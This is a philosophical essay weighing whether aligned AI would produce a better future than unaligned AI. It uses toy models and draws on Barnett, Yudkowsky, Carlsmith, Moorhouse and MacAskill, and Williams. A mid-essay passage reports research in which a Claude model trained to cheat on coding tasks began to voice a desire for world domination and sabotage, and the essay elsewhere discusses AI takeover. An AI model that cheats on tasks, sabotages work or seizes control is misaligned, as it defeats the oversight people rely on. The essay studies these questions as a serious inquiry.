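### A toy model of the disagreement

Some invented numbers show what depends on this. Let *a* be the share of resources that somebody spends deliberately on impartial good. Let *b* be how much good the remaining resources do, per unit, when deliberate spending counts as 1. The value of a future, as a fraction of the best possible, is then

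V = a + (1 − a)b

Suppose that *a* is 0.10 with aligned AI and 0.01 with unaligned AI. The table shows the result for three values of *b*.

| Value of other spending (*b*) | Aligned AI | Unaligned AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.101 | 0.011 | 9.2 |
| 0.05 | 0.145 | 0.060 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.550 | 0.505 | 1.09 |

The future with aligned AI is about nine times better if ordinary activity is nearly worthless, as Barnett's critic believes, but only about 9% better if ordinary activity is worth half as much as deliberate altruism.

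The ratio can mislead a total utilitarian, who cares about the amount of value. As *b* rises from 0.001 to 0.5, the absolute gain from having aligned AI only halves, from 0.090 to 0.045. The loss from a takeover by unaligned AI changes more when compared with the loss from a disaster that leaves the galaxy empty forever, falling from 89% of that loss to 8% over the same range. Someone who ranks unaligned AI alongside the worst possible disasters on impartial grounds therefore has to assume that *b* is low.

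As long as *b* is below 1 and the same in both futures, the future with the higher *a* is better. This is true even if ordinary activity involves so much suffering that *b* is negative, although both futures could then be worse than nothing. A critic who thinks unaligned AI would lead to a better future therefore has to argue that AIs would be more altruistic than humans or that their ordinary activities would be worth more. If ordinary human activity is worth 0.5, ordinary AI activity needs to be worth only about 0.55, but if ordinary human activity is worth 0.001, ordinary AI activity needs to be worth about 92 times as much.

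Nobody can look up *a* or *b*, so wishful thinking could influence the estimate of either. Suppose an honest estimate of *a* would be 0.10 for aligned AI and 0.05 for unaligned AI, with *b* at 0.001. The future with aligned AI is then about twice as good. But a researcher may picture her idealistic friends as the humans in charge and put *a* at 0.15 for aligned AI. She may picture unaligned AI as a paperclip factory and put *a* at 0.03. Her estimates now make the future with aligned AI nearly five times better, and she could defend each of them to a sceptical audience.

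A critic can do the same with *b*. Few people have an intuition for the difference between 0.001 and 0.05, but in the table, raising *b* from 0.001 to 0.05 reduces the advantage of aligned AI from 9.2 times to 2.4 times. Somebody who wants AI to arrive soon might choose 0.05 after thinking about how much she enjoys her ordinary life, which is not obviously an unreasonable way to choose.

In a separate discussion, the critic who stressed deliberate altruism guessed that human control of the future would preserve about two thirds of the value that the critic's own control would, and AI control about one ninth, leaving aside any trade with other civilizations. These guesses, which the critic called incredibly uncertain, make human control about six times better than AI control. But the critic was judging value by the values they would hold after reflection, which match impartial value only if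 reflection would lead the critic to it.

### Whether humans would use the option to change course

Christiano preferred aligned AI even to an unaligned AI that was probably a good successor, because with aligned AI people could take time to think before doing anything irreversible. A commenter made the same point to Barnett.

Barnett replied that keeping this option open appeals only to someone who already thinks human values are special. The people alive today will grow old, die and leave the decision to people with other values, so he doesn't regard waiting as a neutral choice. He is right that waiting has downsides, especially for people who might have lived to benefit from AI. But the option can stay open even if someone else will make the decision. A better objection is that future humans might never choose to hand over control, even if they had good reason to.

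We can add this possibility to the earlier example of waiting, in which a human-run future was worth 40 and an AI-run future was equally likely to be worth 90 or 10. Let *q* be the chance that, if the AI-run future is better, humans will discover this and hand over control. Waiting is then worth 40 + 25*q*, compared with 50 for handing over immediately, so waiting is better only if *q* is more than 0.4. If humans have a 60% chance of discovering the truth, and a 60% chance of acting on it if they do, *q* is 0.36 and they should hand over now. With less promising AIs, waiting would be better even if *q* were very low. Still, the researcher can't just assume that *q* is high. She may find it easy to promise that humanity will step aside in ten thousand years because her own children won't have to do it.

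In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Bentham's Bulldog (2026) is pessimistic about what humans would do with the option. The writer guesses that a fair compromise between reasonable moral theories would achieve less than 10% of the value of the best possible future, and that a human-run future without that guidance would achieve less than 10% of what the compromise would. The default human-run future would then be worth less than 1% of the best possible one, far below the 10% or more in the toy model. The writer's main reason is that few people spend much time working out what would do the most good, and many go on doing things they believe to be wrong. They might well ignore AIs that told them morality required something they didn't like.

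This directly challenges the premise about keeping options open, but it offers little support for unaligned AI. Bentham's Bulldog would hand over most decisions only to AIs that people had good evidence were aligned, that had proved themselves on less important decisions, and that would keep revising their moral views. An AI that had seized power would not meet these conditions. Barnett's critic in the comments similarly thought that anyone who shared Barnett's low expectations of human spending should campaign for humanity to give most of its resources to a carefully chosen AI successor. Humans can choose a successor carefully only if they are still in control when they choose, so even people who want AIs to run the galaxy have a reason to want alignment first.

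### What trained models value so far

Barnett's prediction that AIs trained on human data would resemble humans is easier to test than most claims in this debate. If it's right, *a* may be nearly as high for unaligned AI as for humans.

Some recent work supports him. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a language model first learns from text to imitate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. This would explain why AI assistants can seem so human. Anthropic's shorter account, *The persona selection model*, mentions that the company's assistant, Claude, once promised to bring employees their snacks itself, dressed in a blazer and tie.

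Heylighen (2026) goes further in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. Many people who worry about AI accept the orthogonality thesis, that a mind of any level of intelligence could have almost any aims. Heylighen argues that it doesn't apply to language models, because they absorb human values along with human knowledge. This seems too quick, since a historian can learn everything about the values of the Aztecs without adopting them.

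An AI could also share human values and inherit their faults. Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Speciesism in AI*, gave 17 models a set of 1,003 statements that reflected speciesist attitudes, such as one expressing enthusiasm for a pigskin jacket. On average, the models classified 86% of the statements as speciesist but only 34% as morally wrong. They classified the use of animals for fur as wrong more often (49%) than the use of animals for meat (28%), much as Western societies do. More capable models weren't consistently more critical.

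The researchers also asked four models to continue sentences about killing, processing or eating animals. The models complied an average of 59% of the time when the animals were pigs, cows or chickens, although Gemini 1.5 Pro usually objected. They refused 95% of the time when the animals were cats, dogs or dolphins. It's hard to think of an impartial principle that protects dogs but not pigs, so the models most likely learned the distinction from people.

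Comparisons between models and humans gave mixed results. Seven models all scored between 1.8 and 3.3 on a seven-point scale of speciesist attitudes, below the human average of about 3.6. But when choosing which of two sinking boats to save, they nearly always chose one human over even a hundred dogs or pigs, and favoured humans more strongly than human adults did. In a third test, only one of two patients could have a life-saving medicine. Human participants favoured a human over a chimpanzee regardless of the patients' mental abilities. The models had no preference when the two had equal abilities, and five of the seven favoured the chimpanzee when its abilities were greater.

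Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that the models care more about cognitive capacity than about species. They warn that the models may have seen these questionnaires in training and learned the socially acceptable answers, and that mentioning cognitive capacity may have made the models give it more weight. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently. If the suggestion is right, it isn't entirely reassuring, because an AI that ranked beings by cognitive capacity might rank itself above humans.

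These results fit Barnett's prediction fairly well, since the models have recognisably human values with some differences. They give less support to his further suggestion that AIs could be more utilitarian than humans. Jotautaitė and colleagues also call their findings weak evidence against the assumption that alignment with human wishes will take care of animals.

Human writing also contains villains, and this matters more when alignment fails. *Anthropic (2026) The Persona Selection Model*, a summary of the theory, reports that when Anthropic trained Claude to cheat on coding tasks, the model also began to express a desire for world domination and to show an inclination towards sabotage. The proposed explanation is that cheating suggests a malicious character, so training a model to cheat also brings out that character's other traits. If that's right, a badly trained AI may indeed resemble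 a human, but possibly a malicious one. Such an AI would be less alien than a paperclip maximizer, but the future it created might be worse.

Safety training can also make a model less like a human. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, found that safety training that discourages models from claiming to be conscious also made three small models less inclined to see minds in animals. The models attributed less mind to animals than people do, and the training made their answers to survey questions about values less typical of humans. It would be rash to generalise from three small models to the most advanced ones. But the finding casts doubt on the simple idea that alignment work brings AI closer to human values, and it matters because which beings have minds is one of the most important questions for anyone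 trying to be impartial.

It may also be too early to speak of a model's values at all. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier research in which models gave human-like moral answers, but their concrete judgments often didn't match their stated principles. The models also adapted their justifications to who seemed to be asking. Humans do both too, so this might be another way models resemble them.

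*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested consistency more directly. A model that would rather save ten lives than preserve a famous painting should also prefer saving twenty lives to preserving it. The researchers took statements describing outcomes from an earlier study and had a language model write three worse and three better versions of each. After checking the results, they kept 100 series of seven statements, ordered from worst to best outcome, and had models choose between these and 30 other outcomes. As the outcomes in a series get better, a consistent model's chance of choosing them should never fall. When three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered without reasoning first, 25% to 54% of their sequences of choices passed this test. When they reasoned first, 58% to 74% passed, and the middle-sized model did better than the largest.

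The test is strict, since one small dip is enough to fail it. Ajayi and colleagues also didn't compare the models with people, who might not do well either. But the results still make current models a poor guide to what an AI civilization would want. A system with conflicting preferences would probably have to resolve some of the conflicts before it could carry out plans lasting millions of years, and its answers today don't show which preferences it would keep.

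Nearly all of this evidence also comes from models that companies had trained to be helpful and harmless, so it describes AIs whose alignment partly succeeded. Barnett's prediction is about AIs whose alignment has failed, especially any that take control. The closest example is the Claude model that learned to cheat, and it resembled a kind of human whom few people would want in control.

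## Whether human values lead to impartial values on reflection

Defenders of the convergence claim usually mean what people would want after learning more and thinking for much longer, and hardly any of them think that everything humans want today is good. If people's values would become impartial after such reflection, or if "good" means what people would then want, the imaginary researcher has a principled explanation for why the future she wants for her children is also the one she judges best. She could also argue that humans are the only beings we know of who care about impartial value, or she could stop claiming to be impartial and openly take humanity's side, but all of these defences have drawbacks.

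### If "good" means what we would endorse

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early alignment researcher who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *The Meaning of Right* (2008) that "right" stands for an enormous set of considerations that nobody could write down, such as people's survival, happiness and control over their own lives. The set also includes every moral argument that would persuade us if we heard it. On his account, our present opinions only approximate what is right, and we can be wrong about it, as we can about the answer to a long sum.

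On this view, changing people's wishes doesn't change what is right. If someone slipped Yudkowsky a pill that made him want to kill people, killing would still be wrong, because "right" refers to a particular standard and not to whatever he wants. But that standard comes from human minds. If "good" refers to what human reflection would uncover, it's no coincidence that a future shaped by human reflection would be good. Yudkowsky compares asking why happiness is good to asking why 4 = 4.

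He used to be "very suspicious of anything that looked self-serving", and the idea that humanity could just live and have fun seemed too good to be true. For a time he tried to be ready to obey an external morality, whatever it demanded. He later decided that even this suspicion depended on human standards, because anyone who denies that morality means doing whatever Emperor Ming says must already know something about morality, and that knowledge can only have come from a human mind.

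This is a good reply to someone who doubts every human value at once, but it protects the convergence claim by changing its meaning. An impartial standard gives nobody extra weight for being human, and a definition of "good" can't settle whether human reflection leads to such a standard. Suppose that after a million years of thought, humans still didn't care what happened to chickens. A galaxy full of poultry sheds might then be good in Yudkowsky's sense, but it would still be terrible by an impartial standard.

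Other minds could define their words the same way. In the comments under *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (2008), Yudkowsky told a reader that someone with different values would correctly believe that those values were "frooter" than any others, which isn't the same as better. A civilization devoted to making paperclips could likewise say truthfully that the future it wants is the frootest. Its wishes would match its standard as well as our wishes match our standard, so such a match is no evidence of impartiality.

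The definition also leaves open whose reflection counts. The philosopher Richard Chappell objected that if Bob calls abortion wrong and Sally says it isn't, they are disagreeing, but on Yudkowsky's account each seems to be talking about their own standard. Yudkowsky replied in *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* that Bob can be mistaken about what his own standard implies, for example because he has false beliefs about fetuses or because his upbringing influences him in a way he would reject. Sally thinks most people would agree with her if they knew what she knows, and Bob thinks the same about his view, so they are arguing about a standard they assume they share. If they don't share one, they have different aims and are wrong to think they disagree.

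Chappell answered that some people cannot be persuaded by argument, and that he would still call Bob mistaken if nothing could change Bob's mind. He also asked exactly which facts about Bob determine his standard. That question is hard to answer because people may reach different conclusions depending on which arguments they hear first. Even professional philosophers' judgments about the runaway boxcar depended on the order in which the cases were presented.

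Yudkowsky expects a lot of overlap among humans because their minds work in similar ways, but he doesn't assume that everyone would end up agreeing. For example, if three people find a pie, the idea of taking a third each will occur to all of them. He thinks that what two people would believe after a million years of thought might be much closer than what they believe now, but adds, "Or it might not."

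### Why slightly wrong values might ruin the future

Even close agreement may not be enough. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it inherits human values in detail. He imagines a mind that has nearly all our values but doesn't dislike repetition, so it finds the single best experience and replays it forever. Another mind wants the feeling of discovery or love but doesn't care whether it has discovered or loved anything. A third makes real discoveries but isn't conscious, so nobody enjoys them.

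The general argument, which Joe Carlsmith reconstructs in *An even deeper atheism* (2024), goes roughly as follows:

1. An AI has a goal that resembles human values but isn't quite the same.
2. Among familiar options, the AI's goal and human values mostly favour the same things.
3. A very powerful AI can choose from a far larger range of options, and looks for the one that scores highest on its own goal.
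4. That option is probably very unusual, and the resemblance between the goal and human values no longer holds there. By human values, the option may be no better than a random arrangement of matter.
5. A random arrangement of matter is worth almost nothing.

Step 4 is an extreme case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good guide once somebody tries hard to maximize it. Yudkowsky argues that superintelligence wouldn't by itself make an AI realize that it was wasting the universe, because failed predictions correct false beliefs but not goals. An AI that only wants paperclips can be right about everything and still want paperclips. It would explore new things as long as that helped it make more, but it wouldn't get bored of the best method once it had found it.

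How much a mistake matters depends on the kind of mistake. As an example with invented numbers, suppose value depends only on pleasure (P) and variety (V), and an AI has ten units of effort to divide between them. No split is better than five units on each. The table shows how much of the best possible value remains if the AI ignores variety completely, or if it slightly undervalues variety and spends six units on pleasure and four on variety.

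| How value is calculated | Ignores variety | Undervalues variety |
|---|---|---|
| P × V | 0% | 96% |
| √P + √V | 71% | 99% |
| P + V | 100% | 100% |

Only one of these mistakes is a disaster, and only if pleasure is worthless without variety. Most of Yudkowsky's examples are of this kind, with something essential missing entirely. Carlsmith cites the researcher Katja Grace's point that these are quite specific ways of being slightly wrong. Yudkowsky sometimes makes the broader claim that value falls rapidly with small changes to an exact description of worthwhile happiness, but his examples don't establish it.

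If an AI's score for every possible future is within *e* of that future's true value, the future it chooses can be at most 2*e* worse than the best one, because it can overrate its choice by at most *e* and underrate the best future by at most *e*. Fragility therefore requires a goal that is nearly right in familiar cases but badly wrong in some unfamiliar ones. Both an AI trained on familiar cases and a human could easily have such a goal.

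### Whether other people's values are a threat too

Carlsmith asks why the argument should apply only to AI, since its five steps don't depend on the AI being a machine. Humans also learned their values from familiar cases, have conflicting impulses, and would have to resolve those conflicts as they reflected. Some of his friends would be happy to repeat an ideal experience forever or to live in a machine that simulated a good life, two of Yudkowsky's examples of worthless futures. If they would still want this on reflection, their ideal future is about as bad by Yudkowsky's standard as one full of paperclips.

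Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines in the San Francisco area. Several lines share a track for part of the way, so a passenger there can take any of them, but eventually they separate and go to opposite ends of the map. Similarly, utilitarians, religious believers and people who follow strict moral rules all approve of giving to charity and disapprove of robbing the poor, but with unlimited power they might build completely different worlds. Even classical and negative utilitarians, who often think alike, could want opposite things. The classical utilitarian would fill the universe with bliss, while the negative utilitarian, who cares only about preventing suffering, might prefer it empty.

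Many human wishes are selfish or partial. Bob wants good things for himself and his family, and Sally wants them for herself and hers. They may have the same psychology and still want different people to own the galaxy.

This creates a dilemma for someone who fears AI because she thinks value is fragile. If small differences in values would ruin the future, she should also fear other people, and perhaps herself after a persuasive book changes her values. If they are fairly harmless, an AI with roughly human values may not be so bad. The "deeper atheism" of Carlsmith's title is the extreme conclusion that nobody can be trusted with the future except oneself at this moment. He doesn't accept it, and thinks plenty of humans would do much better than a paperclip maximizer.

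The researcher can avoid the dilemma if humans differ from one another much less than they differ from AIs. Suppose we could measure differences in values, and two people typically differed by 2 while a person and an unaligned AI differed by 20. If it takes a difference of at least 10 to ruin the future, she is right to trust people and fear AI. But if the threshold is 1, she should fear both, and if it is 30, she needn't fear either on these grounds. The general argument for fragility doesn't establish the threshold.

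She might say that human values would grow closer on reflection. Carlsmith calls this a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis", and says it might prompt questions about wishful thinking. It is convenient because it lets someone apply the fragility argument to AI without applying it to her friends. But Yudkowsky's point about shared psychology is a partial defence of the hypothesis, and it's reasonable to expect humans to have more in common with each other than with a machine.

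Much earlier, a reader raised this problem in *What is human morals and metamorals?*, a discussion of Yudkowsky's essay. The reader objected that there is "a lot of room for variance within that human dot", and that a future based on a weighted sum of human moralities could still horrify many humans.

### Shared concerns and limited power

Defenders of the claim can point out that people have a great deal in common. Nearly everyone wants breathable air, and most people care at least a little about what strangers want. Someone who cared about this could leave others room to live as they liked, even if her own ideal future were very different from theirs. Such concern would greatly reduce the danger from other humans. But it isn't obvious how much of it would survive if she no longer needed anyone's cooperation, and an AI could in principle have it too.

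A similar reply is that many human wishes are easy to satisfy. If a few planets are enough to satisfy a person's selfish wishes, she can use the rest of the galaxy for her impartial ones. Carlsmith calls this another convenient empirical assumption and asks whether developers could give an AI wishes that are just as easy to satisfy.

He thinks the danger comes largely from imagining that somebody becomes dictator of the universe and pursues one goal as hard as possible. People have never had identical values, and they have managed to live together partly because laws, rivals and the need to trade have limited what any of them could do. A commenter on his essay added that ordinary population growth fills the world with people who don't share our values, but few of us would be better off with 800 million people instead of eight billion.

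Limiting power doesn't guarantee a good result. If AIs that want staples, drawing pins and paperclips divided a galaxy peacefully, they would still fill it with office supplies. Carlsmith thinks good values need at least enough power behind them to be protected. Human societies with balanced power have also long treated animals badly, since animals have no power to balance against ours.

In a November 2025 essay about how human-like AI motivations need to be, Carlsmith applies the idea of limited optimization to AI more directly. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that letting an AI with imperfect values optimize the whole future would be disastrous. But he thinks developers should aim for AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power, and that such an AI can have rather strange values. For example, if an AI's concept of honesty differed slightly from ours, its most "honest"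 action might sometimes surprise us, but probably wouldn't involve taking over the world. The AI would be applying this standard to each action, not seeking power to create an ideal galaxy.

Carlsmith also thinks AIs learn concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early in training, from human writing, which makes their motives more likely to involve those concepts. By contrast, evolution couldn't give early humans a direct desire to maximize reproductive fitness, because they had no concept of it. He still considers it plausible that AIs' motives will be alien, and finds relying on superintelligent AIs with such motives extremely scary. He disclosed that he was about to start work at Anthropic, which gives him a stake in AI being safe enough to build.

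Carlsmith quotes a recent comment in which Yudkowsky says that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Soares, doesn't rely heavily on the old fragility thesis. Yudkowsky thinks current methods are too crude to produce an AI that gets nearly everything right and misses only music and freedom. So a person can worry about an AI takeover without believing that tiny errors ruin everything. But Carlsmith's proposal leaves the large decisions to humans, so it supports the option claim, that keeping humans in charge preserves the chance to choose well, but gives little evidence about whether they would.

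### Whether reflection would bring people together

Moral truth is one thing that could lead people to agree. *Against Coercion* (2026) compares it to mathematics, where a human, an AI and an extraterrestrial can all reach the same result from a correct proof. If moral truths are like this, an AI that is a genuine moral agent would depart from human values only where humans had got morality wrong. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) suggests that humans and AI might agree on some moral judgments because both can test their views against reasons and counterexamples. It adds that little agreement wouldn't disprove universal moral truths, since either side could be badly mistaken.

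If anyone who reasons well is drawn to the truth, that is encouraging about reflection in general, but it somewhat weakens the researcher's case against unaligned AI, because AIs may be drawn to the truth too. People sometimes rely on this idea when they imagine friendly aliens. Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011), a blog post about whether advanced aliens would experiment on humans, argues that if humans could think of a rule against interfering with less developed civilizations, wiser and more moral aliens would surely think of it too. But the post assumes that the aliens are moral, and a clever alien or AI might understand the rule perfectly without caring about it.

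Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill discuss this gap between knowing what is right and being motivated to do it in *Convergence and Compromise*, part of the "Better Futures" series that Forethought published in 2025. If moral beliefs don't automatically motivate people, everyone could learn the moral truth and ignore it. If they do, some people may avoid learning truths that would make them act against their interests. Someone buying her partner a birthday present might suspect that, after countless years of reflection, she would see no reason to favour her partner over a stranger, but she will probably still buy the present.

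The alternative is that human psychology, rather than moral truth, leads people to the same values. Moorhouse and MacAskill think psychology is too weak to produce the detailed agreement that a nearly ideal future would need. Two people who both become classical utilitarians must still agree on what pleasure is, which experiences are best, and what kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. Most possible experiences may be ones that no human has had. Shared human preferences evolved to deal with food, friends and danger, and may not help much in choosing among these experiences.

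They don't find present agreement very reassuring either, because people have reflected so little. Two walkers who leave the same spot in different directions are still close after ten metres but could be very far apart after a hundred miles. People also have practical reasons to conform. In 1890, under heavy pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church reported a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

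Past moral progress is hard to interpret because we judge it by the values it produced. Even if it was real, it may not continue towards impartial values. Many mistreated groups won better treatment partly by protesting and organising. Chickens, of which humans kill about 200 million a day, can't do this, and neither could digital minds designed never to complain.

Some researchers reject the assumption that human values converge on reflection. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) criticises coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. According to the paper, the proposal treats moral disagreements as the result of misunderstanding, too little time to think, or impulses that people's best selves would reject. The paper argues instead that moralities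 belong to particular cultures and don't rest on a shared human core. *Societal and technological progress* (2025) compares the assumption of convergence to Euclid's parallel axiom, which mathematicians found they could replace and still have a consistent geometry. The paper explores an approach to AI safety that doesn't depend on people eventually agreeing. The possibility of such an approach doesn't show that the assumption is false.

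Moorhouse and MacAskill compare three possibilities: hardly anyone converges on the same values; humans converge with each other but not with AIs or aliens; or a fairly large share of humans, AIs and aliens all converge. They think the second view is common, but that their arguments make it less plausible than the other two. If nothing outside us attracts people to the same values, being human probably isn't enough to make them converge, and if something does, it may attract other minds too. This is a problem for the researcher, because the second possibility would best justify trusting humans and distrusting AI.

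However, Moorhouse and MacAskill are asking for enough agreement to achieve most of the value that the future could have. The claim that aligned AI is better than unaligned AI requires much less, since a human future could be far from ideal and still be much better than an AI one. They also place more hope in partial agreement followed by trade. If most people wanted a pleasant life in the Milky Way, and a minority of total utilitarians wanted every other galaxy they could reach, both could get nearly everything they wanted. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be, and now puts it at 5–10%. But he and Moorhouse warn that threats could destroy much of the value that trade creates. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture them to extract concessions from someone who does.

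They recommend acting mostly as if broad convergence were true, because people can do the most good if it is. Without convergence, they suppose, a person who spent her life seeking power might raise the future's value by a millionth of what it would be if she controlled everything. With broad convergence, they suppose the future would achieve 10% of its potential if humanity survived. She could then do as much good by raising the chance of survival by one in a hundred thousand (0.1 × 0.00001 = 0.000001), which they think is easier. This may be a good reason to plan for convergence, but it isn't evidence that people will converge, and someone who has spent years making such plans might easily forget the difference.

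Human psychology may not stay the same either. In the *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse*, a commenter argued that future people could change themselves and their descendants so much that we should expect them to be very unlike us, and expect the future to be neutral on average. Even if shared psychology did lead everyone to agree, they could agree that humans matter most. That agreement would make human values a clearer target for AI without making them more impartial.

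### Humans as the only known source of impartial values

The researcher doesn't need all humans to become impartial if impartial values would otherwise disappear. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky says he would welcome a galaxy of strange beings with pleasures he couldn't understand. But like Soares, he thinks such a galaxy won't appear unless somebody wants it and works to create it. So a person who cares about every kind of being has a reason to keep humans alive, since they are the only kind known to share that concern.

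This defence gives an impartial reason for protecting humans, so it avoids the circularity of defining "good" by what humans want. But it protects humans only as holders of a minority view, since, as Yudkowsky himself says, only some humans hold it. If an AI held that view more firmly than most people do, the same argument would favour the AI.

Humans are the only species known to have developed impartial values, but this tells us little about how rare those values are. Only beings who have thought of impartial value can ask who holds it, so they will always find themselves as an example. This would be true whether one intelligent species in a million developed such values or nearly all of them did. Similarly, humans are the only species known to have built factory farms, but this isn't strong evidence that other intelligent beings would be kinder.

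### Taking humanity's side openly

Finally, the researcher could admit that she favours humans and deny that this is a fault. The philosopher Bernard Williams defended such a view in his posthumously published essay "The Human Prejudice". The course notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* use the example of a burning building. Hearing that a human being is trapped inside is reason enough for people to try to help, and they don't first ask how intelligent the person is. Williams thought that human beings matter to us, and that we can act on this without justifying it from a standpoint outside our own. He didn't think this made the suffering of other animals unimportant.

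Williams also imagined aliens whose plans for the world were wise and fair-minded but would go badly for humans. He thought the only question left at that point would be "Which side are you on?" *Gorgons Visit Earth* applies this question to aliens who attack without any such justification, but most people would fight those aliens whatever they thought about impartial value. Someone who sides with humanity against the fair-minded aliens has to do so knowing that an impartial judge might favor the aliens.

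*A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau 2016) defends Williams against Peter Singer and Julian Savulescu. Savulescu argues that Williams underestimates how much speciesism resembles racism and sexism, and ignores how arbitrary it is to care about species membership. He also objects that Williams relies on a disputed theory of reasons, on which a person has a reason to do something only if it connects with what she already cares about. On that theory, an appeal to impartial value may give some people no reason to act.

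People who accept partiality still have to decide how far it goes. In *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016) consider whether people may favour humanity as they favour their families, friends or country, and use this to oppose technologies that would radically change human nature. They think Williams and Jerry Cohen suggested something similar but didn't develop it fully. Even partiality towards family has limits. A mother may save her own child before a stranger's, but she may not poison the stranger's child to get hers into a better school. Partiality towards humans might therefore justify preventing an AI takeover without justifying the mistreatment of conscious machines.

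This defence gives the researcher a strong reason to protect her children and everybody else now alive, but much weaker support for her claims about the galaxy. She can't use loyalty to humans to show that trillions of future lives would be better if humans were in control, and it's unclear whether descendants who had redesigned their own minds would still be on her side. She also can no longer tell people who don't share her loyalty that the human future is best for everyone. If the AIs are loyal to their own kind, they can give the same answer to Williams's question, and she can't call them biased for it.

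## Checking how the conclusion was reached

Suppose the researcher doesn't openly take humanity's side, but says that the future she wants for her children is also the best one impartially. Every step of her argument may be defensible, since a biased person can usually find defensible steps. But the way she reached her conclusion may still show signs of bias.

Gregory Lewis, a doctor involved in effective altruism, described several such signs in an essay on what he calls suspicious convergence. It opens with Oliver, who has just argued that giving to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor says she cares mainly about human welfare, Oliver tells her that giving to the opera is best for that too.

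Eleanor has two reasons to be suspicious. Oliver loves opera, so he may have gone looking for arguments in its favour. And even if she knew nothing about Oliver, it would be surprising for the same use of money to come first by two such different standards. How surprising depends on how many options there are and how closely the two standards agree, and we can calculate it in some simple cases.

### When one option wins by two standards

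Lewis imagines scoring every option by both standards. The scores are usually somewhat correlated, but the top option by one standard is seldom the top option by the other, for two reasons. First, there are often trade-offs at the extremes. Fit people can generally both run and throw well, but elite runners and elite throwers train differently. Second, chance matters. Lewis's earlier essay *Why the tails come apart* (2015) points out that although height helps in basketball, many thousands of American men are taller than the average professional player and don't play professionally. Among so many tall men, some will be much better than the tallest at everything else the game requires.

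Replacing meat with substitutes is good for both animals and the climate. But someone who wants to spare as many animals as possible would probably start with chicken, because each bird provides so little meat, while someone who wants to cut emissions would start with beef.

The simplest case has two options and normally distributed scores, meaning that the scores on each standard follow a bell curve. Let ρ be the correlation between the standards, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they agree perfectly. Let p be the chance that the first option scores lower than the second on both standards. Statisticians measure agreement between rankings with a quantity called Kendall's tau, and by the definition in *Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho for normal location-scale and skew-normal scale mixture copulas* (2024), τ = 4p − 1. So p = (1 + τ)/4. The second option is just as likely to be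 the one that loses on both, so the chance that one option wins on both is 2p, or (1 + τ)/2. For normal scores, *The Bivariate Normal Copula* (2009) gives τ = (2/π) arcsin ρ. Therefore

P(same winner on both) = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

This is 50% if the standards are unrelated, about 67% at ρ = 0.5, and about 86% at ρ = 0.9.

With more options, the chance falls. These are the figures for ρ = 0.5:

| Number of options | Chance that one option is best on both |
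|---|---|
| 2 | 67% |
| 3 | 53% |
| 1,000 | about 5% |
| 1,000,000 | about 0.4% |

The chance keeps falling toward zero as options are added, though more slowly when ρ is close to 1. The underlying result comes from Sibuya, who showed in 1960 that for normal scores with ρ below 1, the largest values on the two standards become independent in the limit (described in de Carvalho and Ramos, 2012, *Bivariate Extreme Statistics, II*).

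An option that ranks second, or two-thousandth, may still be very good. For normal scores with correlation ρ, the option that is best by one standard tends to score about ρ times the top score by the other, a result discussed in *On the relation between extremal dependence and concomitants* (Khorrami Chokami and Kratz, 2023). With a million options, the top score is typically about 4.9 standard deviations above average. At ρ = 0.5, the winner by one standard would then score about 2.4 standard deviations above average by the other, which is better than 99% of the options but still below thousands of them.

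All this assumes thin tails, meaning that extreme scores are very rare. Lewis notes that heavier tails make a double winner more likely. *Why the tails (sometimes) don't come apart* adds that heavy tails aren't enough by themselves, because two scores can both have them and be unrelated. Something has to produce extreme scores on both standards, or success on one has to lead to success on the other. The essay's example is Arnold Schwarzenegger, whose bodybuilding fame got him into films and whose film fame helped him become governor of California. Ledford and Tawn (1998), in *Concomitant tail behaviour for extremes*, studied how such links between extremes affect the chance of a double winner. In one of Khorrami Chokami and Kratz's examples, an option with an extremely high score on one standard has about a 71% chance of being equally extreme on the other, however high that score is.

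A common cause can therefore make a convenient agreement much less suspicious. Lewis distrusts the claim that a vegan diet is best for animals, the environment, health and taste. A commenter on his essay recalled an argument that some of these benefits share a cause. Animals use much of their food to move, think and stay alive, so getting food from them takes more land and water than growing plants, and they suffer because they evolved to avoid being eaten. It's then no great coincidence that avoiding meat is good for both animals and the environment, though the argument doesn't extend to taste.

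### A choice of two futures, or of every possible target

The claim that aligned AI is better than unaligned AI compares two options. If aligned AI is better by human values, it has at least an even chance of being better impartially, provided the two standards aren't negatively correlated. A defender's conclusion that aligned AI is impartially better should therefore not be very surprising.

The claim that human values are the best possible target for AI is much bolder. Human values do best by their own standard, but to be best by an impartial standard too, they would have to be at least as good as every one of a vast number of alternatives, including human values with slightly more concern for animals or slightly less attachment to owning things.

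Suppose a biased researcher would always reach the welcome conclusion, and an unbiased one would reach it only as often as it is true. If ρ is 0.5, a critic who initially gives a researcher a 50% chance of being biased should raise that to just 60% when she concludes that aligned AI is better than unaligned AI. If she concludes that human values are the best of a million targets, he should raise it to about 99.6%.

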